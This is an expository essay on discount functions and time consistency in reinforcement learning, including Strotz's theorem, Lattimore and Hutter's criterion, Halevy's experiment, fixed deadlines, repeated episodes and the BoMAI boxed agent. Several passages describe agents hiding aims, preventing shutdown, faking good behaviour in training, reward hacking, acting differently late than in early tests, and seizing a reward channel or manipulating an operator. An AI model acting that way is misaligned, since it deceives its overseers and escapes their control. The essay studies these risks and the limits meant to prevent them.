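# Fixed horizons, receding horizons and discounting: which limits on an agent's concern for the future are stable

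## Discount weights, horizons and an agent's future selves

A discount function sets how much a future reward counts in a present decision. Economists have used discount functions since Paul Samuelson's discounted utility model of 1937 to describe how people trade consumption now against consumption later, and computer scientists use them to set how far ahead an artificial agent plans. A designer can also use one to control an agent by limiting its concern to, for example, the time before a fixed date, or the next hour, a window that moves forward as time passes.

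Those two limits look much the same on the first morning, but they differ later because "the next hour" moves with the agent. An agent whose limit moves may find at noon that it no longer wants what it planned at eleven. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked whether human consumers who are free to reconsider a plan will stick to it, even if everything turns out exactly as expected, and concluded that in general they will not. Whether an artificial agent will stick to its plan depends on the shape of its discount function.

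### Steps, rewards, policies and episodes

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent acts to collect numerical rewards. Time runs in steps numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment (everything outside the agent) returns an observation and a reward. In *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013), every reward is a number between 0 and 1.

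A policy specifies an agent's next action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. An agent that responds to a surprise as its policy prescribes has therefore not changed its plan. The troublesome changes of plan are those an agent makes without having learned anything new.

An episode is a stretch of interaction with a definite start and end, such as one game of chess. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, call an environment episodic if there is a fixed number of steps within which every policy reaches a terminal state. A new episode can then begin from a fresh starting state.

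### The weight on each reward

Write d(k,t) for the discount weight that the agent gives to the reward at step t when it decides at step k. If r(t) is the reward at step t, the agent at step k chooses the policy with the largest total

V(k) = Σ d(k,t) · r(t), summed over t = k, k+1, k+2, …

or, where chance plays a part, the largest expected total. To say that an agent "cares about" a reward is shorthand for saying that the reward has a weight above zero in this sum.

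Suppose an agent at step 1 gives weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 to the first three steps and zero to all later ones. One plan yields a reward of 0.4 at step 1, and another yields a reward of 1 at step 3. The first scores 0.4 and the second 0.25, so the agent chooses the first plan. Multiplying every weight by ten would change the scores to 4 and 2.5 but not the choice. Only the ratios between weights matter within a single decision.

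The notation has two indices because a weight can be delay-based, depending only on the wait, t − k, or date-based, depending only on the calendar step, t. Strotz's example was a glass of champagne next September 26. If he values it according to how far off the day is, its weight is delay-based and will probably rise as the day approaches, but if he values it because the day is his birthday, its weight is date-based and stays the same. Samuelson's model allowed only delay-based weights. Lattimore and Hutter dropped this restriction and let an agent use a different set of weights at every age.

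Six discount functions cover most of the ways to limit or taper an agent's concern.

| Scheme | What the agent counts at step k | Weight d(k,t), for t ≥ k |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | Every reward up to date m in full, and none after it | 1 if t ≤ m, otherwise 0 |
| Repeated episodes | Rewards in the current episode only; a new episode starts when one ends | 1 if t and k fall in the same episode, otherwise 0 |
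| Receding horizon | Rewards in the next H steps, starting with the present one | 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0 |
| Exponential discounting | Every reward, with the weight multiplied by γ (between 0 and 1) for each further step of waiting | γ^(t−k) |
| Power discounting | Every reward, with a weight that falls with its date (β above 1) | t^(−β) |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Every reward, at a discount rate that falls as the wait grows (κ above 0) | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) |

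The names vary across the literature. Exponential discounting is often called "geometric" discounting. Lattimore and Hutter call the receding horizon a "constant horizon" and the fixed deadline a "fixed lifetime". Skalse and Abate use "bounded planning" for counting only the next few steps.

Fixed deadlines and power discounting use weights that depend on a reward's date, while receding horizons and hyperbolic discounting use weights that depend on the delay until the reward. Repeated episodes fit neither description, because the weight also depends on where the episode boundary lies. With ten-step episodes, the reward at step 11 has no weight for the agent at step 10 and full weight one step later. Exponential discounting fits both descriptions. Lattimore and Hutter write its weight as γ^t, which depends on the date. Dividing by γ^k, where k is the current step, gives γ^(t−k), which depends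 on the delay. At any one decision the divisor is the same for every future reward, so both versions lead to the same choices.

### How far ahead an agent looks

Unlike an agent with a deadline, an exponential discounter gives some weight to every future reward, but a reward a thousand steps away may carry too little weight to affect anything it does. The effective horizon is how far ahead the agent must look to cover a stated share of its remaining weight. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, sets the share at one half, so the effective horizon at step k is the smallest h for which the weights from step k + h onwards add up to no more than half the sum of the weights from step k onwards. The choice of one half is a convention. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) leaves the share open and defines the horizon as long enough to cover all but a fraction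 ε of the weight. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, describes this as the distance an agent can plan while still taking into account a proportion 1 − ε of the available return.

For exponential discounting, Hutter's formula for the effective horizon is ln 2 / ln(1/γ), which is about 14 steps when γ = 0.95 and about 69 when γ = 0.99, regardless of the agent's age. Under a fixed deadline of step 100, the effective horizon starts at 50 steps and shrinks to 5 by step 91, when only ten steps are left. With repeated episodes, it shrinks in the same way during each episode and jumps back up when the next one starts. With a receding horizon of H steps, it is always about H/2.

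Under power discounting, by contrast, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. At β = 2, an agent at step k looks roughly k steps ahead. Hutter remarks that people seem to do something similar, seldom planning for many more years than they have already lived. Hyperbolic weights have no effective horizon in this sense, because they shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite and there is no step by which half the total has been reached.

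In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) used a toy problem to show how discounting affects an agent's conduct. At every step, a simulated agent could take an immediate reward of 4 or follow a path that gave no reward until its sixth step, when it gave 1,000. The agent knew exactly how the environment worked, so only the discounting could make a difference. With exponential discounting and γ at 0.4 or below, it took the small reward every time and collected 792 over 200 steps. At 0.6 or above, it waited for the large reward and collected 33,000. At 0.5 it wavered, which Lamont and colleagues attributed to small errors in the agent's approximate planning method, since the two options had nearly the same value at that discount rate.

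### Why a designer might limit an agent's concern

The agent that settled for 792 would be a failure for most purposes, but short-sightedness is attractive because it removes the agent's reasons to prepare for the distant future. A reward with zero weight adds nothing to the total, so an action that leads only to such rewards has no value to the agent. If it gives no weight to anything after Friday, it gains nothing on Thursday by saving money for Saturday or by making sure that nobody can switch it off on Sunday. A good part of the worry about advanced AI concerns this sort of preparation, in which a system gathers resources or hides its aims now for the sake of something much later.

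*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues for the extreme version, an agent that maximises only the reward of the present step. Such an agent has no incentive to carry out long plans or accept a bad result now for a later gain. *MONA* (2025), a proposal for training agents over short horizons, applies the idea to reward hacking, where an agent earns reward in ways its designers did not intend. It treats the length of the horizon as an adjustable trade-off between safety and performance. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether models might fake good behaviour in training to gain power, distinguishes models that want reward on the current episode from those that want to maximise their reward over all time, because the second kind may have reason to play along in training so as to have power afterwards.

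Shortening an agent's effective horizon limits the tasks it can handle. Hutter points out that for every effective horizon there is some task that needs a longer one; five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe but far too few for chess. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* adds that one-step agents leave the user to work out which actions deserve credit for results that arrive much later.

Discount weights limit which rewards an agent counts, but its actions can still have effects beyond its horizon. An agent that runs a factory and counts only profits up to Friday will skip maintenance that would pay off next month, and will ignore the cost of repaying a loan due on Saturday. It can do this damage without planning for the following week or wishing anyone harm, and guarding against it remains the user's job. *MONA* notes that an agent with a short horizon can also stumble into a longer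 hack if the first steps happen to earn high reward within that horizon, although it judges this much less dangerous than an agent that searches for such hacks on purpose. A limit on concern thus removes only the motive for long-range preparation, and does so only if the agent really has the weights its designer intended.

### One agent as a series of selves

That motive stays absent only if the limit itself doesn't change, and the agent may want to change it. Some discount functions give the agent an interest in controlling what it will do later. Whether a function does so depends on whether it is time-consistent, meaning that in every environment, the agent at each step ranks the plans still open to it just as it did before. In an everyday example of inconsistency from Lamont and colleagues, someone plans to finish a task in two hours, but an hour later plans to finish it two hours from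 then.

Strotz's example explains where such reversals come from. Suppose a person decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958. When 1957 arrives, the person will confirm the decision if the relative importance of the two years hasn't changed. But the division will look wrong if 1957 has gained weight just by becoming the present year. The exact criterion for consistency therefore concerns the ratios between weights. It also has to hold in every environment, because an agent with inconsistent weights may go for years without facing a choice that reveals the inconsistency.

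An inconsistent agent can be treated as a series of selves, one per step. Each self has its own weights and controls only the action at its own step. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, a 1999 article on procrastination and self-control, describe this as the approach on which economists had converged, and Lattimore and Hutter turn it into a formal game with one player for every step. Strotz compared the selves to a family of brothers who live off an estate. The eldest divides each year's proceeds, everyone knows that he will die within the year, and the next in line has his own favourites. Treating the agent as a series of selves helps keep track of who decides what, and by which weights, without assuming a theory of personal identity.

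The agent's behavior depends on what it believes about its later selves. A naive agent plans as if they will share its present weights, while a sophisticated agent predicts what they will choose and plans around that. Skalse and Abate show the difference with a gym membership and hyperbolic weights at κ = 1, so that the present step and the two after it have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that is worth 30. The agent can go home at any point, which has a reward of 0 and ends the process. At the start, the agent values joining and exercising at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which is better than going home. Once it has joined, exercising is immediate and the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1, which is worse than going home. The naive agent therefore joins but never exercises. The sophisticated agent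 foresees that it would go home, so it does not join.

Neither of them gets the outcome the first self liked best. An agent might get it through precommitment, which means acting now to remove or penalise options a future self would otherwise take. In the gym example, a contract that fined the agent 2 for going home after joining would be enough, because the agent would then prefer exercising, at −1, to going home, at −2.

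### A payment that rises with waiting

Lattimore and Hutter compare discount functions using a still simpler problem, a close variant of one Hutter used in 2006. At each step t, the agent may take a single payment of t/(t + 1) or wait. The payment on offer is therefore 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and 3/4 at step 3. The agent receives nothing while it waits and nothing more after it takes a payment. The payments involve no chance, and the agent knows the whole schedule from the start.

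A plan in this problem specifies the step at which to take the payment, or says never to take it. Each wait raises the payment by less than the one before. The first adds 1/6, the second 1/12 and the third 1/20, so the payment approaches 1 but never reaches it. For an agent deciding at step k, taking the payment at step t is worth d(k,t) × t/(t + 1), so how long it plans to wait, and whether it later keeps to that plan, depends only on its discount function.

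## Which discount functions keep plans stable

An agent that faces the rising payment will keep to its plan if the relative weights of the remaining steps don't change as it approaches them. Strotz showed in 1955 that when weights depend only on delay, exponential discounting is the only discount function that guarantees this. People often repeat his result without the condition about delay. That version is false, and the discount functions it wrongly rules out include two of the most useful ways to limit an agent's concern for the future.

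### Strotz's theorem

Strotz's consumer has a fixed stock to use up by a final date and decides how quickly to consume it. The best plan spreads the stock so that the value of a little extra consumption, multiplied by the weight of its date, is the same on every date. If it were higher in March than in June, moving some consumption from June to March would improve the plan. Later, the consumer solves the problem again with the remaining stock. The stock and the consumer's tastes are as expected, but every remaining date is closer, so its weight has changed.

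A new plan matches the rest of the old one only if the relative weights of the remaining dates have not changed. In continuous time, which Strotz used, this requires the weight to fall at a constant proportional rate as the delay grows. If one more year of delay cuts the weight by a tenth, it must do so whether the reward is one year away or thirty. Strotz called this the "harmony case". He supposed that most people are born overvaluing the near future and learn from their upbringing to plan with a constant discount rate.

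The theorem constrains only the part of the weight that depends on delay. In Strotz's formula, this part multiplies a utility that may itself vary with the calendar date. Suppose a consumer discounts by a factor of 0.9 per day of delay and enjoys champagne five times as much on birthdays. The combined weight on a glass of champagne jumps once a year, so it does not follow an exponential curve. The consumer's plans are still stable, because the ratio of the weights on any two dates is the same whenever the consumer compares them. Strotz's model therefore includes stable agents whose overall weights are not exponential.

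### The general criterion

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, asked which discount functions are time-consistent if the weight d(k,t) can be any number from 0 to 1. Their theorem, which they proved again by a slightly different route in the journal version, gives an exact answer:

A discount function is time-consistent if and only if, for every step k, there is a positive number α(k) such that d(k,t) = α(k) · d(1,t) for all t ≥ k.

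At step k, the agent's weights for the remaining steps must be its original weights for those steps, all multiplied by the same number, though this number may differ from one step to the next. Strotz came close to this condition when he generalised his model. He noted that the weights at two moments must be positive multiples of each other, but he considered only weights that depend on the delay until a reward.

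The criterion is sufficient. At step k, the agent scores each plan still open to it by adding up d(k,t) · r(t) over the remaining steps. If the criterion holds, this score is α(k) times the score that the agent's original weights would give to the same rewards, so the plans stay in the same order. Rewards from before step k don't affect this order, since they are the same for every plan still open. When outcomes are random, the same argument applies to expected rewards.

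We can show that the criterion is necessary by constructing, for any discount function that breaks it, an environment in which the agent's ranking changes. In the first case, some date t has zero weight at step 1 but positive weight at step k, or the reverse. If the agent can choose at step k between nothing and a reward at date t, its selves at steps 1 and k rank the options differently, because one is indifferent and the other wants the reward.

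If there is no such date, both selves give positive weight to the same dates, and the criterion can fail only because no single multiplier fits all of them. There must then be two dates, t₁ and a later one t₂, for which the ratio d(1,t₂)/d(1,t₁) differs from d(k,t₂)/d(k,t₁). Let the agent choose at step k between a reward of r at t₁ and a reward of 1 at t₂, with r halfway between the two ratios. The self at step 1 prefers the later reward if r · d(1,t₁) is less than d(1,t₂), which is to say if r is below its ratio. The self at step k applies the same test with its own ratio. Since r is above one ratio and below the other, one self wants the early reward and the other wants the late one. (Weights that rise with time could put r above 1, the largest reward allowed. Dividing both rewards by r solves this without affecting either preference.)

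Hyperbolic weights with κ = 1 can make an agent abandon its plan. At step 1, the agent gives steps 2 and 3 weights of 1/2 and 1/3, a ratio of 2/3. At step 2, it gives them weights of 1 and 1/2, a ratio of 1/2. Suppose the agent can have 0.58 at step 2, which is about halfway between the two ratios, or 1 at step 3. At step 1 it plans to wait, because 0.58 × 1/2 = 0.29 is less than 1/3. At step 2 it takes the smaller payment, because 0.58 is more than 1/2. Power discounting with β = 2 gives the same two steps weights of 1/4 and 1/9 at both decisions. The ratio stays at 4/9, so no payment at step 2 would make the agent change its plan.

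The proof needs only a single choice between two rewards, with no randomness or hidden information, to expose an inconsistent discount function. The theorem assumes that the agent adds up weighted rewards and that a best plan exists. Where the weights have an infinite sum, as hyperbolic weights do, Lattimore and Hutter guarantee a best plan by considering only environments in which the total remaining value shrinks towards zero. They expect the proof to carry over to continuous time almost unchanged.

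### Why exponential discounting is not the only stable kind

Strotz's result follows from the general criterion in a few lines. If weights depend only on delay, write w(n) for the weight on a reward n steps away. A reward at step t is t − 1 steps away at step 1 and t − 2 steps away at step 2. The criterion for step 2 then becomes

w(t − 2) = α(2) · w(t − 1) for all t ≥ 2.

Setting t = 2 gives w(1) = w(0)/α(2), setting t = 3 gives w(2) = w(1)/α(2), and so on, so each weight is the previous one multiplied by 1/α(2). Calling that factor γ gives w(n) = w(0) · γⁿ, which is exponential discounting. Since Lattimore and Hutter do not allow weights above 1, γ cannot be above 1 either, but it can equal 1, in which case the agent does not discount. Every other delay-based rule is inconsistent, including a variant of hyperbolic discounting that Lattimore and Hutter mention, which raises the whole weight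 to a power above 1 so that the weights have a finite sum.

Date-based weights, by contrast, meet the criterion with α(k) = 1 at every step, because the weight on step t is the same number g(t) no matter when the agent decides. The list g(1), g(2), g(3) and so on can contain any numbers. Conversely, every time-consistent discount function is a date-based list, apart from a multiplier at each decision that affects no choice.

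The weights need not be sensible for the plan to be stable. Suppose an agent facing the payment of t/(t + 1) gives weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 to the first three steps and zero to all later ones. At step 1, it values taking the payment at once at 0.25, at step 2 at 0.13 and at step 3 at 0.675, so it plans to wait for step 3. At step 2 it compares 0.13 with 0.675 and waits as planned, and at step 3 it takes the payment. Caring so little about step 2 would be hard to justify, but the agent never has a reason to change its plan.

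A consistent agent can also become more patient over time. Under power discounting with β = 2, step 2 has a quarter of the weight of step 1, while step 12 has 84% of the weight of step 11. The agent is therefore very impatient at step 1 and fairly patient by step 11. Its plans are stable because it already weighted steps 11 and 12 in the same proportion at step 1. An exponential discounter whose γ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 at step 10 also becomes more patient, but the relative weights it gives to later steps change. Offered a reward of 0.7 at step 11 or 1 at step 12, it plans at step 1 to take the 0.7, because step 12 has half the weight of step 11. At step 10 it prefers to wait for the larger reward, because step 12 now has 90% of the weight of step 11.

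The claim that only exponential discounting is time-consistent is thus true of weights that depend only on delay, but not of weights in general. The unqualified claim still appears in recent work. Skalse and Abate write that exponential discounting is the only temporally consistent form, and refer to Strotz and to Lattimore and Hutter for a proof. This is correct within their paper because they define a discount function as a rule that assigns a weight to each delay. That definition excludes fixed calendar deadlines and power discounting, so a reader who overlooks it will wrongly conclude that both are unstable.

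Kim and Lee (2026) use the term far more broadly. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, a theoretical paper on agents that learn to act well in almost any environment, they call any list of non-negative date-based weights with a finite sum a "time-consistent discount sequence", and give exponential discounting as an example.

In philosophy and the social sciences, the short form has become a claim about rationality. Callender (2021) describes a common view, which he calls the Standard Model, that a rational person discounts future utility exponentially. Time consistency alone cannot justify this requirement, which also needs a reason why weights should depend only on delay.

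For an artificial agent, delay-only weights are a design decision. A program that replans at each step with the same table of weights, counted from the present, uses delay-only weights automatically. To use date-based weights, the program must also keep track of the current step. A fixed deadline also requires someone to choose the agent's lifetime in advance, as Lattimore and Hutter point out.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

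Part of the confusion comes from treating three properties as one. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, an experimental study of how people choose between earlier and later payments, defines each of them separately. Imagine asking someone for the smallest payment that would make up for a week's delay in receiving $100, in three situations:

- A: asked today, about $100 today or more in a week.
- B: asked today, about $100 in four weeks or more in five.
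- C: asked four weeks from now, about $100 on that day or more a week later.

Suppose a person chooses between two payments a week apart. Let A be the choice made today between payments now and next week, B the choice made today between payments in weeks 4 and 5, and C the choice between those same two payments made in week 4. Stationarity requires A = B, so delaying both payments equally doesn't change today's choice. Time invariance requires A = C, so the choice between "now" and "next week" doesn't depend on the date. Time consistency requires B = C, so the person's choice between the payments in weeks 4 and 5 is the same beforehand and when week 4 arrives.

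Only the last of these concerns whether a person keeps to a plan. But the three equalities link the same three answers, so any two imply the third. If A = B and A = C, for instance, then B = C. Halevy proves this for payments and dates in general, without assuming that people add up weighted rewards.

For an agent that adds up weighted rewards, time invariance means that the weights are delay-based, and time consistency means that they are date-based, up to the usual multiplier. Stationarity means that the agent discounts exponentially at each decision, although γ may change between decisions. Strotz's theorem is then one case of Halevy's proposition, because delay-based weights that are also time-consistent must be stationary, and so exponential. The agent whose γ rises at step 10 is stationary at every decision but neither time-invariant nor time-consistent.

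Stationarity is the easiest of the three for an agent to do without. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says that time consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none. In his example, a person's preferences about wine violate stationarity, but the person and their future self agree on whether wine on day 10 would be better than no wine. A fixed deadline violates stationarity just as harmlessly. An agent with a deadline at step 100 would give up 0.5 at step 98 for 1 at step 99, but not 0.5 at step 100 for 1 at step 101, even though the delay is one step in both cases. The agent's later selves agree with both judgements.

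### What people do when asked twice

Researchers studying time preference had usually asked people, in a single session, how much they would demand for a week's delay from today and for a week's delay a month from now. People who demand more for the first delay violate stationarity, and researchers have often inferred that they will also break their plans. That inference depends on time invariance, which a single session can't test, so Halevy asked the same people the same questions again some weeks later.

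He recruited first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia through their weekly tutorials. They would be coming back anyway, so collecting a later payment required no extra trip. On each line of a list, students chose between $100 and a sum paid one week later, which ranged from $99 to $110 in steps of $1. The line at which a student switched to the later payment was taken as the answer to the question. The $100 was payable at once on one list and in four weeks on another. Four weeks later, students completed a list for question C without seeing their earlier answers. Parallel lists used $10 in place of $100. The money was real, but only a few students in each tutorial, drawn at random, were paid from the $100 lists.

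In the main experiment, a coin toss decided whether the payment for weeks 4 and 5 followed the student's first answer or the second, so that students had reason to take both seriously. But a student could protect against the coin toss by giving the same answer twice, which would look like consistency. Halevy therefore ran a second version with a five-week gap. At the start, he told students only that there would be a second part, and he based the payment for that part entirely on their later answers.

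The results for the $100 lists, counting two answers as equal only if the student switched on the same line, were as follows:

| Properties that held | Main experiment (117 students) | Second version (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) |
| Time invariance only | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| Stationarity only | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) |
| Time consistency only | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) |
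| None | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) |

In the main experiment, 56 of the 117 students (48%) were time-consistent. In the second version, where giving the same answer twice did not work as a hedge, the share was 42%, so hedging is unlikely to explain most of the consistency in the main experiment. Counting students as consistent if their answers differed by no more than one line raises the shares to 60% and 56%, respectively.

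Students' answers to the two questions on the first day were a poor guide to who would change their mind. In the main experiment, 25 students looked stable on that day but later changed their minds, and another 15 looked unstable but did not. Judging by stationarity alone would have misclassified 40 of the 117, about a third. The assumption that only delay matters did no better, since just 53 students gave time-invariant answers. Hyperbolic discounting predicts that a person will be time-invariant but especially impatient about payments available at once. This pattern fitted 3 students in the main experiment and 5 in the second version.

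We can't conclude from these figures that half the students had inconsistent discount functions. A student may run short of cash during the four weeks and then demand more for waiting, whatever weights they give to the future. That would be a response to new circumstances, and the theorem is about changes of plan that occur even when everything goes as expected. Halevy finds signs of such cash shortages in his data. In the main experiment, 25 students took every immediate payment on one of the lists that offered $100 on the spot, and only 4 of them were time-invariant. Leaving out all 25 raises the share of time-consistent students to 51 out of 92, or 55%.

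The use of money in these choices also matters, because people need not spend it on the day they receive it. Halevy discusses an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger in which people were inconsistent, on average, about when to do unpleasant work but not about when to receive money. He thinks the difference may come from how the experiment was set up. His own results do show that time invariance is a substantive assumption about an agent, and that many people's choices violate it.

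### A reversal in some environments, not in all

An agent whose weights fail the criterion may still keep to most of its plans. In the hyperbolic example, with a payment of r at step 2 and 1 at step 3, the agent changes its mind only if r is between 1/2 and 2/3. Below 1/2 it waits as planned, and above 2/3 it takes the early payment as planned. If r were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the agent would change its mind one time in six.

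Two neighbouring selves also disagree much less when both payments are far away. If the payments arrive at steps 102 and 103, the selves at steps 1 and 2 disagree only if r lies in an interval less than 0.0001 wide, close to 0.99. Most of the disagreement occurs when the earlier payment is about to arrive.

Programs that play games such as chess often search a fixed number of moves ahead, which gives them a receding horizon. They are inconsistent by the general criterion, but Lattimore and Hutter remark that serious inconsistency seems rare among them in practice, and presume this is because most strategic games lack a reward structure like that of the rising payment. This is their impression, not a measured result, but it fits the theorem. An agent that never reverses itself in testing may have consistent weights, or the tests may not have included a choice that would make it reverse. A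 designer who knows the discount function can tell whether the weights are consistent by checking the ratios between them, without any tests.

The criterion shows only whether an agent is consistent, not how much an inconsistent agent stands to lose. Lattimore and Hutter prove separately that the loss is small if the weights are nearly consistent.

The table below applies the criterion to the six main schemes and to two other cases, an agent that does not discount and an exponential discounter whose γ changes with age. For rewards from step k onwards, the second column compares the agent's weights at step k with its weights at step 1.

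| Scheme | What happens to the weights by step k | Time-invariant | Stationary | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | Nothing; each date keeps its weight of 1 or 0 | No | No | Yes |
| Repeated episodes | Rewards in a new episode go from 0 to 1 when it starts | No | No | No |
| Receding horizon | Rewards go from 0 to 1 as they come within H steps | Yes | No | No |
| Exponential discounting | All are multiplied by 1/γ^(k−1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
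| Power discounting | Nothing; each date keeps its weight of t^(−β) | No | No | Yes |
| Hyperbolic discounting | All rise, but nearer rewards gain proportionally more | Yes | No | No |
| No discounting | Nothing; every weight is always 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exponential discounting with a changing γ | The ratio between successive dates changes with γ | No | Yes | No |

Repeated episodes fail the stability condition without causing conflict, because an agent that gives no weight to later episodes does not mind what its later selves do in them. The same is true of a receding horizon of one step (H = 1). A receding horizon of two or more steps (H ≥ 2) produces real reversals of plans.

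## Fixed deadlines and repeated episodes

An agent with a fixed deadline keeps to its plans because the weight it gives each date doesn't depend on when it decides.

Suppose the deadline is step 10. At step 1, the agent assigns a value of t/(t + 1) to taking the payment at step t if t is 10 or less, and zero if t is later. The highest of these values is 10/11, so the agent plans to wait until step 10. At step 9 it compares 9/10 now with 10/11 at the next step, and waits. At step 10 a later payment would be worth nothing to it, so it takes the 10/11 as planned.

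The deadline also ensures that a best plan exists. An agent that counted all rewards equally forever would always gain by waiting one more step, so it could improve on any plan.

### What a deadline costs

A stable plan can still call for very different actions early and late. Suppose a worn machine earns the agent 0.5 per step. The agent can spend one step repairing it, during which it earns nothing, and the machine then earns 0.6 per step. With a deadline at step 100, an agent at step k gets 0.5 × (101 − k) if it carries on without the repair and 0.6 × (100 − k) if it repairs the machine first. At step 50 the agent should make the repair, which gets it 30 instead of 25.5. At step 95 the two options are equal, and at step 97 the agent should skip the repair, which would get it 1.8 instead of 2.

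The agent is following the same policy it had at step 1, which was to repair a worn machine before step 95 and to ignore one afterwards. But someone who had watched it for ninety steps would have seen it repair every worn machine, and could easily expect it to continue. Tests early in the agent's life are therefore weak evidence of how it will act in its last few steps.

The same arithmetic applies to anything that reduces reward now but increases it later. If an agent keeps its promises to a supplier only because the supplier's goodwill is useful, keeping each promise is worth less as the deadline approaches, and keeping the last may be worth nothing. An operator who controls the agent through the prospect of future rewards faces the same problem, because at the final step there is no later reward to withhold.

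The agent must know the current step to follow such a plan. The same worn machine should be repaired at step 50 but not at step 97, so a policy based only on the machine's condition cannot be right at both steps. The same problem arises with time limits in reinforcement-learning code. If the deadline is too early, the agent neglects work that would have paid off soon afterwards, and if it is too late, long preparations remain worthwhile for longer. Lattimore and Hutter also object that a fixed lifetime makes asymptotic analysis meaningless. Theorists often judge a learning agent by its long-run performance, which is undefined for an agent that stops counting rewards at step 100.

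After the deadline, every policy has a total value of zero, so every action is equally good to the agent. Unless someone has switched it off, the program keeps running, and its rule for breaking ties alone determines what it does. An arbitrary rule does no harm in Lattimore and Hutter's proofs, but the choice of rule matters a great deal in a working machine. A designer who wants the agent to stop could write a tie-breaking rule that favours doing nothing, or build a separate switch. The agent gains nothing by staying on past its deadline or by moving the deadline back, but it won't tidy up beforehand. For example, it will leave a furnace burning at step 100 if turning it off would reduce its reward by 0.01.

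### A new deadline each time

A designer who still has work for the agent after its deadline can set a new deadline. Doing this every time a deadline passes produces repeated episodes. During an episode, the agent behaves like any agent with a fixed deadline, and all its selves agree. Selves disagree only when they belong to different episodes.

Lattimore and Hutter do not discuss this scheme. The derivation that follows applies their definitions to it and is not a published result.

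Suppose each episode lasts ten steps. The criterion requires a positive number α(11) for which d(11,15) = α(11) · d(1,15). The left side is 1 because steps 11 and 15 are in the same episode. The right side is 0 for any α(11) because steps 1 and 15 are in different episodes. Repeated episodes are therefore not time-consistent.

Yet the earlier self loses nothing, judged by its own weights. Lattimore and Hutter measure such losses by regret, which is the highest total the first self could have obtained by controlling every later action, minus the total it gets when each later self does as it prefers. Both totals use the first self's weights. The first self counts only the rewards from steps 1 to 10. The selves at those steps all weigh these rewards alike, so each follows the plan the first self thinks best. The selves from step 11 onwards have different preferences, but they act after the ten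 rewards have arrived and cannot change them. The regret is therefore zero in every environment, and the same argument applies to the first self of any later episode.

The agent therefore has no reason to restrict its later selves. A device that limited its choices from step 11 onwards could not raise the total reward for the current episode, and would lower it if installing the device meant giving up any of that reward. This holds whether the agent is naive or sophisticated. A sophisticated agent would correctly predict that its later selves will care about other rewards, but it would have no reason to act on that prediction.

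The agent also has no reason to protect reward in later episodes. Suppose that at step 10 it can get a reward of 0.50 and leave the machinery intact, or get 0.51 and wreck it. The next episode yields 10 if the machinery is intact and nothing if it is wrecked. The agent takes the 0.51. At step 11 it would give up several units of reward to have prevented this, but the machinery is already wrecked. Even if both actions yielded 0.50, the agent would be indifferent between them, and an arbitrary tie-breaking rule might pick the one that wrecks the machinery.

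The damage an agent leaves at the end of an episode matters when the next episode starts from the same environment. A factory opens on Tuesday with whatever tools Monday's episode left behind, whereas every chess game starts from a fresh board. The factory's owner eventually bears the loss, so a designer who cares about it has to penalize the agent for the damage before the episode ends.

The absence of regret also depends on the new deadline arriving only after the old one has expired. Suppose that, in the rising-payment example with a deadline at step 10, the designer moves the deadline to step 20 while the agent is waiting at step 8. The agent now waits until step 20 and takes 20/21. This payment is worth nothing by the agent's original weights, so its earlier selves lose the whole 10/11 they expected. If the agent at step 7 had foreseen the change, it would have done better by those weights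 to take the 7/8 available then.

### BoMAI: episodes in a sealed room

The derivation assumed that nobody can change a reward after it has arrived. This is true by definition in the theory, but in a real computer the reward is a number in memory, and a clever enough agent might find a way to have someone alter it.

A capable agent that maximised reward over its whole life might do best to seize control of whatever delivers the reward and stop people from taking it back. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed an agent that would have no reason to do this, BoMAI ("Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence"), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They revised the design and some of the proofs in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

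BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. At every step, the agent prints some text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the room's only door, the computer runs through the remaining steps of the episode, with a reward of 0 for each, before the door opens. Pressing the button after step 40 of a 100-step episode therefore forfeits the rewards for the last 60 steps. The next episode starts only when an operator begins it, and the door then locks again.

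The argument for safety is that BoMAI chooses its actions only for the reward in the current episode, and no change in the outside world can increase that reward. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot do anything there until the door opens. By then the episode is over and its rewards are settled. Cohen and colleagues call BoMAI unambitious in this sense.

This argument depends on both the episodes and the room. Even with the same episodes, an agent with an internet connection could try to take control of its reward channel before the episode ended. If the agent were confined to the room but cared about later episodes, it could persuade the operator to go out and do something that would increase its reward in one of them. The rule about the door is also needed, because an agent that could go on collecting rewards while the door was open might benefit from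 sending the operator on an errand.

BoMAI has to learn all of this. It starts with a huge collection of world-models, which are programs that predict the next reply and reward from everything that has happened so far. Before each episode it picks the most probable model and works out which policy would earn the most reward in that episode if the model were true. In some episodes, a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the actions instead. This is more likely the more the agent expects to learn from the mentor. The rule for when the mentor takes over has to come from outside the agent's reward, because an agent that counts only the current episode gains nothing from learning things that help only in later ones.

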